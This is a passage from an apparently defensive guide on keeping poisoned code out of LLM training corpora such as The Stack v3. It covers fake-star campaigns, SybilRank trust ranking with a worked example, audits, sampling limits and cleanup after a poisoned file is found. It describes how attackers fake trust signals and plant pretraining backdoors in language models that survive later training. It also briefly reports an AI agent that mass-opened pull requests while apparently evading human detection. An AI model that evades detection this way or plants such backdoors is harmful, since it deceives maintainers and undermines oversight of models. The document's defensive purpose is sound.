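A curator can set a higher cap for owners who show evidence of real work. The best evidence is something the owner can't produce alone. Hao He and colleagues found that repositories with fake-star campaigns rarely had issues, pull requests or comments, which are much harder to fake than stars.

Few of these projects were used in other people's software. Only 229 of the 18,617 flagged repositories were linked to published packages, and those packages numbered 738. The median package had 380 stars, but 70.46% of the packages had no dependent packages and 77.50% had no dependent repositories on GitHub. Many honest packages have no dependents either, and He and colleagues give no figures for unflagged packages with similar star counts, so it is hard to say how unusual this is.

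The accounts behind the stars are harder to judge. About 78% of them did almost nothing except star repositories, but 14.76% looked realistic. Starring made up only 29% of that group's activity, compared with 40% for uploading code and 18% for creating repositories. Some of these accounts seemed to upload artificial projects to avoid detection. The researchers couldn't tell whether others were real, so StarScout may have flagged some real users by mistake. Age doesn't help much, because the accounts that StarScout flagged for starring in lockstep stayed active about as long as ordinary ones.

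| Signal | How an attacker could produce it | Honest work that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository age | Wait, or take over an old account | New projects |
| Steady commits | Generate them alone | Finished exercises and small tools |
| Issues and comments from others | Run several accounts | Most solo projects |
| Pull requests merged by established projects | Write useful contributions | People who only publish their own code |
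| Dependent packages | Publish a second package that uses the first | Applications and teaching material |

Some of this cooperation has become easier to get. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its GitHub account's creation on 1 February 2026. Major projects merged several of them. By default, 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg* now scores contributors only on the share of their pull requests that projects have merged. It flags accounts less than a year old but doesn't change their score, so a new agent with a good merge rate would score well.

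The curator also has to check what a count measures. The Stack v3 records only open issues and open pull requests, so a project whose maintainer has closed every issue has the same issue count, zero, as a project that nobody uses. The curator has to get total counts from GitHub.

Any rule that requires cooperation between developers hurts solo developers most. One sample row in The Stack v3 is a weekend training project with 74 commits and no stars, forks, open issues or open pull requests. Jahanshahi and Mockus (*Cracks in The Stack*, 2025) found that 58% of the files in The Stack v2 had never changed after their creation. They suggest that such code probably gets little use and recommend favouring files with more changes. But they did not test whether unchanged files are worse. A rule requiring at least one change would discard more than half of the files, and an attacker could satisfy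 it by editing each file once.

It therefore seems better to use these signals to decide which projects get extra weight or a higher cap. Code from unknown developers can stay in the main corpus under the normal cap.

### Spreading trust from known accounts

Cooperation is good evidence only if the people who cooperate are real. Someone with 50 sybil accounts can have them comment on each other's projects. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF OpenJS Alert for Social Engineering Takeovers of Open Source Projects* warns maintainers about endorsements from such "sock puppets". A curator can address this by starting with accounts known to be real and measuring how well other accounts are connected to them.

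Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed a method of this kind called SybilRank. It works on a network of mutual links, such as friendships, in which both sides have agreed to the connection:

1. Choose some accounts that a person has checked, and divide a fixed amount of trust among them.
2. Have each account split all its trust equally among its neighbours, and repeat this about log n times, where n is the number of accounts.
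3. Divide each account's trust by its number of links, and rank the accounts by the result.

If T_i(v) is the trust of account v after i rounds and deg(u) is the number of links u has, then

T_i(v) = Σ T_{i−1}(u) / deg(u), summed over all neighbours u of v

Suppose A, B, C and D are real accounts that all link to each other, and W, X, Y and Z are fakes that all link to each other. The only link between the two groups joins D and W. The curator has checked A and gives it 432 units of trust.

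| | A | B | C | D | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 432 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 132 | 84 | 84 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 109 | 24 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Links | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 26.7 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

After three rounds, every real account scores far above every fake one, because little trust has crossed the single link. The rounds have to stop early because, if they continued indefinitely, all eight accounts would end up with the same score of 16.6.

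SybilRank relies on fakes having few links to real users. If X, Y and Z each gained a link to a different real account (A, B and C), the ranking would fail. After three rounds, X would score 16.9, the same as B, C and D. A, which the curator had checked, would score 10.1, the same as the other three fakes.

When fake accounts have only a few, randomly placed links to real accounts, and the real accounts are well connected, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows at most in proportion to g log n, where g is the number of those links. An attacker therefore gains little from creating more fakes without more links to real accounts.

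Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, judging by manually inspected samples, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. Just above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. The team also had to leave out very new users, whose few links made them look fake.

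A later review, *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), concludes that the assumption about links doesn't hold in real social networks. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes attackers who use some fake accounts to find out which real users accept strangers, then have their other fakes contact only those users.

Researchers have tried to repair the method by identifying users who are likely to accept requests from fake accounts. The system in *Íntegro* (2017) predicts who these users are and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that this made detection at Tuenti up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, improved several detection methods by first finding out how selected users responded to fake requests.

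On GitHub, a curator would have to choose links that need consent from both sides. Stars and follows don't qualify, because any fake account can star a famous project. A merged pull request is better, since a maintainer has accepted it. *A network-centric approach for estimating trust between open source software developers* (2019) offers some support for this idea. It spread trust through a network of 24,315 GitHub developers and found that projects were more likely to accept contributions from developers it rated as trusted. But it didn't test whether accounts were fake.

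Some open-source projects now record trust explicitly. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a system in which only vouched users can contribute to a project, and its contributors can denounce bad users. Projects can also use each other's lists, according to the Vouch README on Ecosyste.ms. A curator could use vouched accounts as starting points, although a project may vouch for someone after one helpful contribution.

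The AI agent that TechNadu describes gained links to several real projects in two weeks, so the assumption behind SybilRank may be weak on GitHub too. The method would also give no trust to honest developers who have never worked with anyone. A low rank should therefore mean "unknown" and leave the normal cap in place. A high rank could justify raising the cap, but not removing it.

### Matching the corpus against suspect lists

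Once the corpus is finished, a curator can check what got through. There seems to be no published audit comparing a code corpus with lists of suspect repositories. The closest is Jahanshahi and Mockus's study, which matched file hashes from The Stack v2 to the public history of open-source code to find known bugs and licensing problems. Zhao and colleagues scanned repositories from StarScout's list for malware but did not check whether any were in a training set.

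The data for such an audit is already public, including the lists from StarScout, Island and Orchid's *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*. Orchid also published the search script, so an auditor can look for newer copies. The Stack v3 gives each repository's name, numeric ID and latest commit.

These identifiers can give different answers. An owner can rename a repository, so matching by numeric ID is more reliable than matching by name if the suspect list includes the ID. A matching commit ID shows that the corpus contains the exact version someone reported, but a missing match proves little for the copies Orchid found, because their owners kept replacing the latest commit. The dates also matter, because an attacker may have taken over a clean project after the crawl.

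An auditor should also compare file hashes, since the repository listed for a file may not be where the code came from. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that about 11% of the files in the smallest version of The Stack v2 had been reused in other projects. For 62% of those files, the dataset listed a different repository from the one where the file first appeared.

A match justifies reviewing the code but doesn't prove that it is harmful. When Zhao and colleagues built their test set for Java, PHP and Go, they started with 870 repositories that another tool had flagged as potentially malicious. Three reviewers checked the code and project descriptions, and the final set had 298. They excluded Android malware because their detector doesn't support it, and they also removed false alarms and spam without malicious code.

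The auditor can next check whether a suspect repository displaced someone else's code during deduplication. For each of its files, the auditor can use the group numbers in Hugging Face's full version of The Stack v3 to list the other repositories with a near-duplicate and see which copy the star-based tie-break kept. If the suspect repository's copy was kept and differs from the others, someone should read the difference.

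### Why few known suspects is weak reassurance

An audit of The Stack v3 against StarScout's list would probably find few matches. Of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, only 1,783, or 9.6%, still existed in January 2025. Hugging Face finished its crawl that August, so unless someone restored a deleted repository, at most 1,783 could be in the full corpus. That is about one in 126,000 of its 224 million repositories. The true number is probably lower, because He and colleagues reported another 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all were gone by August. Older datasets may contain some of the repositories that have since disappeared.

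This limit covers only campaigns that StarScout detected. If it found 81% of all campaigns, as it did in the test on the Stargazers Ghost Network, and flagged no repositories wrongly, it missed about 4,300 repositories. If GitHub overlooked these too, they might have survived at the same rate as ordinary repositories, about 95%. Nearly 4,100 would then still have been online, more than twice the number of known survivors.

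A poisoner's repositories may also have little in common with those on the list, because The Stack v3 requires no stars for projects that aren't forks. Most of the deleted repositories were probably malware, and GitHub has much less reason to remove neat code with weak encryption. StarScout's data ends in December 2024, seven months before the crawl ended.

If each of the known survivors held one poisoned file, those files alone would be more than enough to plant the crude backdoor tested in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

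### What a random sample can rule out

Random sampling can find problems that no list covers. If a share p of the files is poisoned, the chance of finding none among n random files is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a corpus of a billion files, a sample with no poisoned files gives these limits:

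| Files checked | Upper limit on the poisoned share | Poisoned files that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 12 million | 1 in 4 million | 250 |

Ruling out a poisoning rate of one file in a million therefore requires checking about three million files. At a minute per file, that is 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. Even after that, the corpus could contain 1,000 poisoned files.

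The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned file. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3 / (ns), so a reviewer who misses half would need to read six million files. A curator can estimate s by mixing known harmful files into the review sample, without adding them to the corpus. Automatic tools can read millions of files, but they may recognise only a small share of those with subtle flaws.

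This formula holds only if the auditor draws files individually. If they draw whole repositories to save time, n is the number of repositories drawn, and the limit applies to the share of repositories with any poison. Jahanshahi and Mockus selected one file in 128 by its hash, which makes a sample easy to reproduce. But if a curator announced that rule before a crawl, an attacker could make small edits to a file until its hash fell outside the sample. Combining each hash with a random number chosen after the crawl would prevent this.

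Reading a sample of a few thousand files can show that 2% of the corpus has a common security flaw, or that a filter has let through an unexpected kind of spam, but it can't show that a rare attack is absent. To look for rare attacks, it makes more sense to check every file in a small group that looks suspicious or gets a lot of weight in training.

### What to do after finding a poisoned file

The curator should first save a private copy of the evidence, because GitHub may soon delete the repository. The curator should then find every other copy of the repository's code, including altered versions in the same duplicate group. The StarCoder paper (Li et al.) explains that The Stack's opt-out process removes individual repositories, so code copied elsewhere can stay in the dataset.

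Deleting a poisoned file can also leave a gap, because deduplication may have kept that file and dropped the clean original. The curator should exclude the attacker's repositories, choose again within each affected group of duplicates and restore the best remaining file. The curator should also check the attacker's other projects and any synthetic exercises or rewritten files that the pipeline made from the poisoned ones.

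The Stack offers a precedent for cleaning up a release. Li and colleagues report that a scanner on Hugging Face identified 654 unsafe files in the dataset, and the team removed them before releasing version 1.2. The Stack v3 already has a process for patch releases, which Hugging Face uses to remove the code of developers who opt out. Its changelog so far lists only the initial version.

A patched release should have its own version number and a list of the hashes of the removed files. People who have downloaded 15.9 terabytes can then delete those files without downloading everything again. Listing hashes also avoids spreading the harmful code or publicly accusing an owner who may be innocent. If the published text was redacted, the list should include hashes of the redacted files, because redaction changes a file's hash.

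The curator should announce the problem on the dataset's page and contact the makers of known models and derived datasets directly. A useful notice lists the affected versions, when the files entered the dataset, the behaviour they seem designed to cause and, if known, its trigger. The curator should also report the files to GitHub so that the next crawler doesn't collect them.

Removing a file from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Developers first need to check whether their own filters kept the file and how often the model trained on it, then test the model for the suspected behaviour. Further training on clean data may not remove that behaviour, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived later stages of training. If the poisoned files entered only near the end of training, developers can return to a version of the model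 saved before then and repeat the rest with the patched data.
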